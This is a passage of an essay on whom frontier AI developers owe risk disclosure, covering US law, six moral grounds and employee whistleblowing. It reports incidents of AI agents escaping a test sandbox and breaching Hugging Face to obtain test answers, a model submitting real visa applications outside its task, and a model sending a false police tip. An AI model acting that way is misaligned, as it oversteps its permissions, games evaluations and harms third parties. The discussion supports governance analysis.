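# To whom AI developers owe risk disclosure: regulators, users or the public

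## Who is owed a warning and who is told

AI risk disclosure is the practice of companies that build AI systems telling others what they know about the dangers of those systems. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their models for signs of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over an AI system, and they usually learn of a danger before anyone else does. A company that finds a danger can tell a government in confidence, publish a report, warn whoever could fix the vulnerability, or keep quiet. This raises the questions of how much the company should reveal, to whom it owes the information, and whether telling one party, such as a government, fulfils its duty to everyone else.

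### A finding before release

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its testers switch off the model's safeguards and ask it to attack a replica of the software that controls chlorine dosing at water treatment plants, and the attack works. A moderately skilled person with the same help could poison the water of a large city. With the safeguards on, the model refuses most such requests, though the testers have got past the refusals a few times. So far there are no victims, and only people inside the company know about the test results.

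The company could tell any of these:

- its own staff, most of whom had no part in the tests and some of whom might object to the release;
- the users of the model, who may think twice about connecting it to anything important;
- a regulator with legal power over the company;
- a safety institute, which is a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and which could repeat the test;
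- the makers of the control software, who can repair it;
- the public at home, which drinks the water;
- the public abroad, where plants run the same software and where people have no vote over the company's regulator.

They would not all need the same message. The software makers need the exact steps of the attack to fix the vulnerability. A resident needs to know that there is a danger and what to do about it, but publishing the exact steps for her would also help the attacker. So being owed a warning need not mean being owed everything the company knows.

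### The person owed and the person told

Everyday talk of "telling people" about a risk mixes up three roles. The claimant is the person the company owes the warning to and wrongs by staying silent. The recipient is the person or body the company actually tells. The beneficiary is whoever ends up better off because the information got out, and may be neither the claimant nor the recipient.

Suppose the developer tells only the maker of the control software, and the maker repairs the flaw before the model goes on sale. The city's residents benefit without ever hearing of the flaw. Whether the developer owed them a warning too, even though the repair kept them safe, depends on why it owed anyone a warning. If warnings exist only to prevent injury, the residents have nothing left to complain about. If people are entitled to decide for themselves which risks they run, the developer and the software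 maker took that decision away from the residents for some weeks.

People can also benefit from disclosure without being owed it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that records of AI failures help insurers judge which controls reduce risk. Few people, though, would say that a developer wrongs an insurance company by not supplying those records.

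A duty is fulfilled when the person it is owed to has no further complaint, so she is the one to ask whether it has been fulfilled, whoever received the disclosure. Suppose the developer reports its finding to a regulator in confidence, the regulator files the report, and a month after the release an attacker uses the model to poison the water. A resident asks why nobody warned her. The developer can truthfully say that it told the regulator, but that may not answer her question.

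Telling the regulator about a risk counts as warning the person at risk if the regulator receives the warning on her behalf, as a tenant's lawyer can. If the tenant has authorised the lawyer to accept notices, a landlord who sends one to the lawyer has given notice, even if the lawyer leaves it in a drawer, and the tenant's complaint is then against the lawyer. But if the landlord sends the letter by a courier who loses it, the tenant still has no notice and the landlord still has to give it. Likewise, if the regulator is only meant to pass the warning on and fails to do so, the developer still owes it.

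A public body needs two things to stand in for the person owed a warning and not just pass the warning on. It needs the authority to receive warnings for her, which a national government plausibly has for its own citizens and much less plausibly for foreigners. It also needs to be able to use the warning for her good, which means hearing enough, early enough, with some power to act. A developer that reports to an office it knows is powerless has little justification to offer her afterwards.

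*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that American state agencies can act on a warning or pass it to someone who can. The state laws on incident reports require little more than a date and a brief summary, and states often lack the expertise and resources to handle threats to national security. Some state laws also restrict what an agency may share from companies' assessments of models used internally, often before or without any release. By contrast, a bill before Congress would require warnings to be passed on. As PYMNTS describes it, AI companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department after discovering certain dangerous incidents, and in the gravest cases the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress.

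Officials have treated the organisations affected by an incident and the public as separate parties, each owed disclosure. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form and went looking for the real one when the copy failed to load. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company told the State Department on 8 October and contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI. Anthropic also published an account that did not name the affected systems. The task force's leaders said they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". On their view, then, Anthropic had to inform both the systems'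 owners and the public, even after reporting to the White House.

The same batch of disclosures included a false tip about a homicide, which an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the complaint is mainly about slow detection. A duty to warn does little good unless developers also have some duty to look for such incidents.

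### Why outsiders cannot find out for themselves

Residents and their government mostly can't test the model themselves, so the developer's silence matters more. The public gets a system card (also called a model card), the developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, issued around its release. Few residents will ever read one, so they depend on the journalists and researchers who do. Safety institutes sometimes get pre-deployment access, which lets them test the model before release, but they too start out knowing much less about it than the company does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to test the finished product, do most of the checking of safety claims. Companies can also use models internally without regulators knowing.

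Even a determined outsider with access to a released model cannot see everything its developer sees. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, one of them unreleased, and had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the public product. Nobody outside the company could have run this test. The AI agents built on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still did not know at that point, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether anything similar had happened before, and how soon OpenAI had alerted those affected.

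Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities.

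Some evidence on what companies voluntarily disclose comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how a company manages risk internally, so public statements are one of the few signals available. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. However, a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it without managing it, and the sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded. The study is therefore decent evidence about large companies in general and weaker evidence about the few that matter most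 here.

### What American law requires

United States law mostly does not require the company in the water case to speak up. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found in September 2026 that no federal law deals specifically with companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. There is also no broad duty to make public dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Some narrower rules apply. Merken and Scarcella describe the first three in the table below, and the details of the state laws come from Arnold and Llerena.

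| Rule | What triggers it | Who hears | The water case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission rules for public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Investors, within four business days | No incident, so no duty |
| Data-breach laws in all 50 states | Exposure of certain personal information | The people whose data it was, and in some cases regulators | No data exposed |
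| Federal Trade Commission powers over unfair or deceptive practices | Misrepresenting a system's safety, for instance by concealing known weaknesses | Nobody in advance; the commission can act against the company | A risk for the company if it calls the model safe |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | A "critical safety incident" | A state authority | Probably no duty to report |

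The investor rule also has a gap, since several frontier developers have not been public companies. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing only in October 2026. The consumer-protection rule applies more to what a company says than to what it knows. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that regulators and litigants may now compare every transparency report and incident disclosure with what the firm tells investors, customers and the public. That gives companies a reason to keep their statements consistent, and perhaps also a reason to say less, because a company that has published little has fewer statements to contradict.

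The state laws come closest to covering the water case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and California's also makes large developers publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks. But the three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. That category would not cover the water case, because the model did what the testers asked and deceived nobody.

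Arnold and Llerena object to such conditions because officials need a report to work out whether an event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, but these laws require one only after someone has established both. The problem is even clearer for warnings, because a rule that waits for injury produces a record that is useful to the next city but comes too late for the one where people were hurt.

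Negligence law can apply even where no statute requires a warning. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already carry weight in American negligence cases, because courts consider whether conduct was reasonable, not merely whether it was customary. Their example is a 1932 case in which a tugboat was held in breach for lacking a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A developer that kept quiet about the water finding might well lose a lawsuit on similar reasoning. The prospect of losing could push it to warn people in time, though the suit itself would come only after the poisoning.

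The US government acted quickly in the autumn of 2026, but without making law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues observed that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

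A day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. These are broader than the state laws in one respect. By Hoefer's account, a "control incident" is one in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and the agencies also want to hear about near misses. The water finding would still not be covered, because the danger comes from what the model can do when instructed.

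None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

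A general duty to disclose would have drawbacks. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. The task force apparently shares this concern. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Arnold and Llerena worry that if companies must report whatever their risk assessments find, but need not assess thoroughly, they have an incentive to assess less. The developer in the water case, for example, could have avoided the question of disclosure by not building the replica. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies anonymise and aggregate some of their reports.

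## The moral reasons for disclosure and the people each one names

The law leaves most of the water case open, so whom the developer owes a warning depends on the moral reason for giving one, which philosophers call the ground of the duty. Six grounds could support disclosure: a user's consent to a product, people's exposure to a risk that others impose on them, the ability to prevent the harm, self-government, dependence on knowledge that only the company has, and taking part in making the hazard. A reader may doubt that all six are good reasons, but each, if sound, would mean that the developer owes particular people a warning, and those people often differ from one ground to another.

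### What makes a duty owed to someone

People owe some duties to nobody in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of affluent people's duty to give to charity. A rich man who gives nothing may act wrongly, but no particular poor person can say that he wronged her. Someone who breaks a promise, however, wrongs the person he made it to. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in particular, such as the duty to keep a promise, a directed duty. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the practical difference lies in what happens after a breach, when the person owed the duty should get the apology and the redress and has the power to forgive. If the duty to warn is undirected, a resident of the poisoned city can condemn the developer's silence, as anyone can, but if the developer owed her the warning, it also owes her an apology and redress.

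There are two main accounts of what determines whom a duty is owed to. On the will theory, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defended, we owe a duty to whoever controls it. *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan 2005) describes full control as the power to release the other person from the duty, to choose whether to enforce it after a breach, and to waive compensation. The will theory is modelled on contracts. If only state officials can enforce an incident-reporting law, then on this theory companies owe their reports to the state, and residents merely benefit. The theory has trouble with people who cannot exercise these powers. A woman in a coma can't waive or enforce a duty, yet it is hard to believe that nobody owes her a duty not to assault her. The theory also rules out claims that nobody may waive, such as the claim not to be enslaved.

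Under the interest theory, whom a duty is owed to depends on whose good it serves. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, holds that someone has a right when an aspect of her well-being is, other things being equal, sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. The duty must also make a significant difference to that interest. Without a threshold like this, the theory would count too many people as owed the duty. Sreenivasan's example is a promise to your brother that you will pay your sister £100, which she will spend on her child. The child gains from the payment, but you don't owe it to the child. Raz's test excludes the child because an interest in getting a present is hardly enough by itself to oblige you to pay the child's mother. For much the same reason, it excludes the insurers who would like to see records of AI failures.

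Sreenivasan combines the two theories. In one formulation, you owe a duty to a person if the rules on who can waive it, whether or not they include her, exist because they serve her interests best. Someone else can then hold the power to waive it in trust for her, as a surrogate does for an incompetent patient. Sreenivasan applies this to criminal law, where public prosecutors control the duties. Criminals owe their duties to individuals if prosecutors have this control because that best protects each member of the public, but not if they have it to keep the administration of justice consistent. Where both reasons apply, the answer depends on which would win if they conflicted.

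The same test applies to AI regulators. A law might require companies to report their findings to a regulator in confidence because residents could not judge test results and attackers would see anything residents were told. The companies would then owe the reports to the residents, and the regulator would receive them on the residents' behalf. But if the law chose a single confidential office because it was convenient for officials or companies, the residents would have no claim under that law, and any claim they had on other grounds would remain unmet.

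R. Jay Wallace goes furthest in extending directed duties. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he models them on promises but denies that the two people need any history with each other. On his view, we owe things to anyone whose interests our actions might affect, including strangers and future people, so a resident who has never heard of the developer can have a claim against it. No account of directed duties has won general agreement. In *Directed Duties*, May (2015) finds serious difficulties in the theories based on control, interests and the standing to make demands.

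### Millions of people slightly at risk

Suppose releasing the water model creates a one in a thousand chance that someone poisons a city of two million people, and that the poison would kill one resident in a hundred. Each resident faces an added one in 100,000 chance of death, and the expected number of deaths is 20. Now suppose the attacker is equally likely to choose any of a hundred such cities. Each resident's added risk falls to one in ten million, but expected deaths remain 20. The theories disagree about how spreading the risk affects each resident's claim to disclosure.

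On the will theory, the developer owes disclosure to whoever has the power to waive or enforce the duty, whatever the size of the risk. That control is awkward for millions of people to share. Sreenivasan points out that one person can owe duties with the same content to several people, so a resident who waives disclosure gives up only her own claim, and the developer still owes her neighbours. Two million people will never all waive the duty or agree on how to enforce it, so some public body will end up with the control, which raises the question of whether it holds that control for their sake.

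On the interest theory, whether a tiny risk can justify a duty depends on the duty. One resident's one-in-ten-million risk is a poor reason to make the company cancel a release, but a much better reason to make it publish a page of plain text. Raz also allows the interests of many people to add up. A journalist's right to protect her sources has the weight it does because the public benefits from it. Sreenivasan objects that this uses the individual to serve other people's interests, and would weigh her interest on its own. If her interest is too weak to justify the duty, the duty may still be weighty, but it isn't owed to her. On Sreenivasan's view, a developer that didn't disclose the risk could be responsible for 20 expected deaths without having wronged any resident merely by leaving her at risk.

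Wallace's treatment of aid to the poor suggests a way to keep the individual claim. According to Kumar (2020), in *The Moral Nexus*, a review of Wallace's book, each person in need can demand that each affluent person contribute a fair share to a collective effort, but not that a particular donor help her. By analogy, a resident could insist that the developer do its part in a system of warnings that works for people like her, but not that it send her a letter. Kumar doubts that every miser wrongs every needy person, and thinks people can hold a wrongdoer to account for failing to justify its conduct to them even when it has violated nobody's claim. That would let two million residents blame the developer without showing that it owed each of them a warning.

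### Consent and exposure

Consent to a product is the narrowest of the six grounds, since it covers only the people who use the model and the risks they take on by using it. The usual comparison is with medicine, where a doctor must tell a patient the risks before treating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes rules that let a proxy consent for a patient who can't make decisions. A capable adult doesn't need a proxy, so only an agent she has chosen could hear the risks for her. Whether she can waive the disclosure is less clear. Sreenivasan notes that American law seems to let patients do so, but that this makes no sense if consent requires understanding what one has been told. A user deciding whether to connect the model to her accounts doesn't need dangerous details such as attack instructions, so the developer can leave them out. The water finding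 barely concerns her as a user, because the poison would go to people who may never have used the model.

A duty based on exposure to risk covers those people. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something overrides it, as something often must. Contract theories of morality rest on consent among everyone involved, and *Risk Ethics* considers extending that condition to risk. If each exposed person had to actually agree, any one of them could veto a factory or a road. If it is enough that reasonable people would agree, no one has a veto, but a company also doesn't need to tell anyone about the risk, because it can work out on its own what reasonable people would accept.

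Hansson argues that a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them gain from being able to drive. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, summarise this approach for health care. They consider whether risks and advantages are fairly distributed, whether people accept the risks, and how much they can influence them. People who don't know about a risk can't accept or influence it, so the last two considerations call for disclosure. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, also sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it. The residents in the water case are exposed, decide nothing, and benefit only so far as the model is useful to them in other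 ways. The shareholders and executives benefit and decide, and are no more exposed than any other resident.

A narrower version of the right would still cover the case. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, Lercher defends a right against risks that people impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally. The developer might have been endangering the residents without fault before the test, but releasing the model unchanged once it has the result looks reckless at best.

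Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. They compare the strongest objection any one person has to allowing an action with the strongest objection any one person has to forbidding it, without adding objections together. When an action is risky, the result can depend on when they make this comparison. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, makes it before anyone knows who will be hurt, so a person's objection is weaker the less likely she is to be harmed. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case in which a hazardous substance must be released over either Florida, where one known man will certainly lose a leg, or California, where each of forty million people will face a small risk of death. On Frick's approach, the man's objection outweighs that of any single Californian, so the substance should be released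 over California, even if somebody there will very probably die.

This makes each person's claim to protection from a catastrophe very weak. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that nobody has much of a claim to protection from human extinction, and that future people have even less, because any one of them will almost certainly never exist. Some philosophers take such results as a reason to reject or limit the approach. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that the approach may not supply a whole ethics of risk. Tomi Francis objects that it gives implausible priority to identified victims over statistical ones, and argues that we should sometimes remove a small risk of serious harm from very many people instead of saving a few from certain harm of the same kind.

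This dispute matters more for whether to release the model than for whether to tell people about it, because there is usually little to weigh against even a small claim to be told. Each shareholder bears only a small part of the company's lost sales. On Frick's approach, the claim of an engineer who would certainly lose her job over the publication might outweigh that of a resident facing a one-in-ten-million risk, but most notices don't harm anyone that much. The residents themselves have a stronger objection, because publishing the attack would raise the risk to every one of them.

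A resident told that someone might poison some city's water at some time after the release could do almost nothing to protect herself. If exposure matters because people need protection, she has little use for the notice but a strong claim that the developer tell someone who can protect her, such as a competent regulator or the software maker, instead. If it matters because people are entitled to accept risks or object to them, as Hansson's approach suggests, she has a claim to be told before the release, when objecting might still change something. Anyone told in her place would then need authority to accept the risk for her. On either view, she could waive her own claim but nobody else's. If the information is dangerous, that would justify keeping the method secret, and probably also keeping quiet about the affected software for a time.

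### Ability to act and self-government

The people exposed to a risk are often not the ones who can reduce it. Suppose a developer learns of a flaw in a water plant's software that could let someone poison a city. Under the exposure criterion, the developer should warn the residents, who would suffer the harm. Under the capacity criterion, it should warn the software maker and the plant operators, who can repair the flaw. The capacity criterion mostly identifies who should receive the warning, even when it is owed to someone else. If the developer says nothing to the maker and the city is poisoned, the residents are the ones with a complaint, although the maker has its own grievance over the damage to its business. So the maker can't waive the warning on the residents' behalf by saying it would rather not know. The developer may instead tell someone else, such as a security agency, if that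 body could fix the flaw as well and as quickly. The danger is a reason to send the warning privately, but the warning should still be specific.

The argument from self-government doesn't depend on who would be hurt. Raz thinks that in modern states, with their large bureaucracies, the right to take part in politics obliges the government to publish its plans and reasons, except in special cases such as defence secrets. Extending that duty from governments to companies requires the further premise that voters can't decide how to govern AI when companies hold the facts they would need. On that premise, the developer owes its finding to every citizen of the country that governs it, including those whose water comes from a well. It owes nothing on this ground to a city abroad whose water plant runs the same software.

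Who could waive such a claim depends on whether the public holds it as a body or each citizen holds her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, the philosopher Adina Preda, who accepts the will theory of rights, thinks a group can have rights only if it is organised and has a procedure for reaching decisions. An electorate can decide through its legislature, which could in a sense waive the claim by passing a law that keeps some findings secret. A single citizen's lack of interest in politics doesn't release developers from what they owe the others. Under this argument for disclosure, telling the government in confidence is a poor substitute for telling the public, because citizens also have to judge how their government handles such warnings. Developers can be excused for withholding details that are dangerous to publish, preferably under rules that citizens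 know about.

### Dependence and taking part

The residents also depend on the developer because it knows something they cannot find out. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that we have responsibilities to everyone who is vulnerable to our actions and choices, not just to people we have made promises to or signed contracts with. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* describes these as special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, what we do. The main opposing view, which *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* calls voluntaristic, is that nobody has special responsibilities they didn't choose to take on. On that view, a developer could say that it never agreed to look after the water supply.

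Much of the support for Goodin's account comes from cases in which duties don't seem to depend on agreement. *Professional Responsibilities* applies it to doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose duties follow from how vulnerable their clients are to their decisions. Clients are vulnerable largely because they know less than the professional, as when a patient can't read her own scan. *The Stranger Ethic* adds refugees and injured strangers, who depend on help from people who never agreed to give it. An AI developer is like the doctor in knowing more than the people at risk, and like a passer-by in having no prior relationship with them.

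This ground covers everyone who depends on the firm, including people who don't rely on it. Relying on a firm means acting on what it tells you, as a customer does when she reads the system card before buying, or a safety institute does when it plans its own tests around the company's results. A resident who has never heard of the developer doesn't rely on it, but she still depends on it, because whether her plant gets repaired in time depends on what the developer does with its finding. Goodin clearly means to include people like her, since the point of the theory is to reach beyond those who have dealings with us.

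While reliance may be too narrow a test, vulnerability can easily become too wide. Zagorac describes a concept of vulnerability as part of the human condition, which would make everyone vulnerable and give the developer no reason to warn one person before another. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, report a narrower definition, on which vulnerable people are at increased risk of harm or less able to protect themselves. Goodin's principle is more specific still, because it concerns vulnerability to a particular agent's choices. A developer can then sort cases by asking whether disclosure would change what happens to a person, and whether anyone else could warn her, or protect her without being told of the risk.

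A resident whose plant runs the software passes both tests, whether at home or abroad. A resident of a city with different equipment fails the first, although self-government may still entitle her to hear about the flaw. The software maker passes both, since it can't repair a flaw it doesn't know it has. The ground therefore covers many people who don't rely on the developer, but far from everyone. It also comes in degrees and can end. If a safety institute repeats the developer's test and gets the same result, the residents are just as exposed as before, but they depend less on the developer because someone else now knows.

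The two grounds also differ in strength when the model adds little to the danger. Suppose the test had shown that the chlorine software accepts commands from anyone on the internet without a password. Any hacker could exploit that without the model, so releasing the model would add little to the residents' risk, and exposure would give the developer almost no reason to speak. But the developer would still know something the residents' safety depended on, so dependence would give it nearly as much reason to speak as before.

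The developer can satisfy the residents' claim by telling a stand-in, such as a regulator, if that removes the danger or at least leaves the residents with someone capable of protecting them. The residents then depend on the regulator, as a patient whose doctor refers her depends on the specialist. A resident seems unable to waive the claim, because she doesn't know the fact she would be agreeing not to hear. On Sreenivasan's account, this doesn't weaken the claim if she is better off without the power to waive it. The danger of releasing the information counts for more on this ground than on most, because the purpose of disclosure here is to protect her. A public notice that invited an attack would defeat that purpose, but the developer would still have to tell someone who could help.

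People whose work goes into the model are owed disclosure because they help make the hazard. Staff who had nothing to do with the test are still contributing to a product that could poison a city, and some would stop if they knew. Complicity is personal, so telling a manager or a staff representative isn't enough. An employee can say she would prefer not to know, but that wouldn't free her of responsibility towards the residents. The danger of leaks may justify keeping the exact steps from her, but she doesn't need them to decide whether to keep working on the model.

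### The water case under all six grounds

The table gives the results when the developer has the finding but has not yet released the model or told anyone. It assumes the software maker needs some weeks to write a fix.

| Ground | Whom the developer owes | Would telling a stand-in be enough? | Can the claimant waive it? | Does danger excuse silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a product | Users, but only about risks to themselves | Only an agent the user chose | Perhaps, if she knows what she is giving up | Only about the method |
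| Exposure to imposed risk | Residents whose plants run the software, at home and abroad | Yes, if the point is protection; otherwise only with authority to accept the risk for them | Each for herself | About the method, and for a time about which software |
| Ability to prevent harm | The software maker and plant operators as recipients, for the residents' sake | Anyone who can repair the flaw as well and as fast | Not by the recipients | No, but the channel should be private |
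| Self-government | All citizens at home | Not a government acting in secret | Only collectively, by law | About details, under known rules |
| Dependence on special knowledge | The same residents, and the software maker, until someone else knows | Yes, if it can protect them | Hardly | Towards the public, but not towards everyone |
| Taking part in making the hazard | Staff who work on the model | No | Yes, without shedding responsibility | Only about the method |

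The grounds agree most clearly on telling the software maker. The capacity criterion applies to it directly, and exposure and dependence also support telling it, because repairing the software protects the residents. None of the other grounds gives a reason against telling it. No ground entitles residents, users or citizens to the exact steps of the attack. Several grounds allow the developer to tell the regulator and the safety institute, but none gives either of them a complaint if they are not told.

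The moral reasons for disclosure conflict over when to tell the public about a flaw. People's dependence on the developer supports a few weeks of silence while it writes a fix, and so does their exposure to the risk, if the aim is to protect them. But if people are entitled to accept or refuse the risk, or to govern the company that creates it, they need to know before the release, even if the fix would arrive in time to prevent harm. The developer could avoid this conflict by postponing the release until the fix is in place, though it would lose something by waiting.

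The grounds also differ on whether foreigners are owed disclosure. Exposure and dependence apply equally to people abroad and at home, but the self-government of the developer's own country gives foreigners no claim. Foreigners could claim a say if everyone affected by a decision should have one. Future people raise a further difficulty, because the decision may affect who is born. Staff have a claim as staff only because of their own part in the work, and the developer could satisfy every other ground without telling them anything.

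If the developer cancelled the release, users would have no product to consent to, and the developer would no longer expose the residents to any risk except the chance that someone steals the model. But it would still owe the software maker a warning, because the flaw would remain in the chlorine software and another company's model might find the same attack a few months later.

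## Employees and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

Employees of a frontier AI developer work more closely with its models than anyone else, and they help create any hazards the models pose. But the public dispute between AI companies and their staff has mostly been about what staff may tell others. It began with the documents OpenAI gave departing employees to sign.

### The exit agreements and the open letter

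In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen, forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026), he risked nearly $2 million in equity.

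Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he had not known about the provision and should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most former employees from the clauses on 23 May. But the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that American law usually lets competent adults sign away whatever rights they like. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a whistleblower, but she would not know until after she had spoken.

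On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but only one of the seven, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed as a current employee. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which called on companies to commit to four principles:

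1. They would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

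The signatories qualified their last request by accepting that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they said, staff should stay free to go to the public.

The letter's four requests concern what staff may say, and none would require a company to tell its employees anything. The signatories assumed that staff already had the information. They argued that companies hold much private information about their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public. On this argument, companies owe disclosure to the public, and employees provide it. In the water case, the few testers who saw the attack work would be freer to speak, but their colleagues would learn of it only if a tester chose to tell them.

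### Staff as exposed workers

Industrial safety law offers one reason to tell staff about risks directly, which is that they are the people exposed to them. In November 1983, when workers often handled drums marked only with a trade name, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the Hazard Communication Standard. It required chemical manufacturers to assess the hazards of their products, label the containers and supply a data sheet for each substance, and it required employers to train the workers who used the substances. The standard first covered manufacturing, and OSHA extended it to other employers in 1987.

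Most AI staff don't fit this pattern because their jobs don't put them at greater risk than the public. An engineer who trained the water model is no more likely than her neighbours to drink poisoned water. If her city's plant runs the vulnerable software, she has the same claim to a warning as any other resident.

OSHA's hazard communication standard is still a useful precedent for warning people of a danger without revealing the details behind it. A manufacturer could keep a chemical's identity secret, but its data sheet still had to describe the chemical's properties and effects, and in an emergency the manufacturer had to name the chemical to the doctor treating a worker. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could not deny workers and their representatives all access to trade-secret information, and OSHA then let them obtain it if they agreed to keep it confidential. An AI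 developer could likewise tell its engineers that a model can attack a water plant's controls without disclosing the steps.

### Staff as the people who can raise an alarm

Another argument is that staff should know about dangers because they can act on them. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues make a version of it in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025), citing evidence that whistleblowers speed up the detection and correction of problems more than outside monitoring does. They expect the advantage to be greater in AI, where recognising a danger often takes deep familiarity with the system.

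This is the capacity criterion applied inside the company, so the company would tell staff for the residents' sake. It is a reason to tell a few people with the expertise to judge the finding, but not everyone who worked on the model. The argument would be much weaker if an outside auditor had the same access. It also depends on staff being able to use what they know, since telling engineers does nothing for the residents if the company then forbids them to repeat it. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

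### Staff as participants

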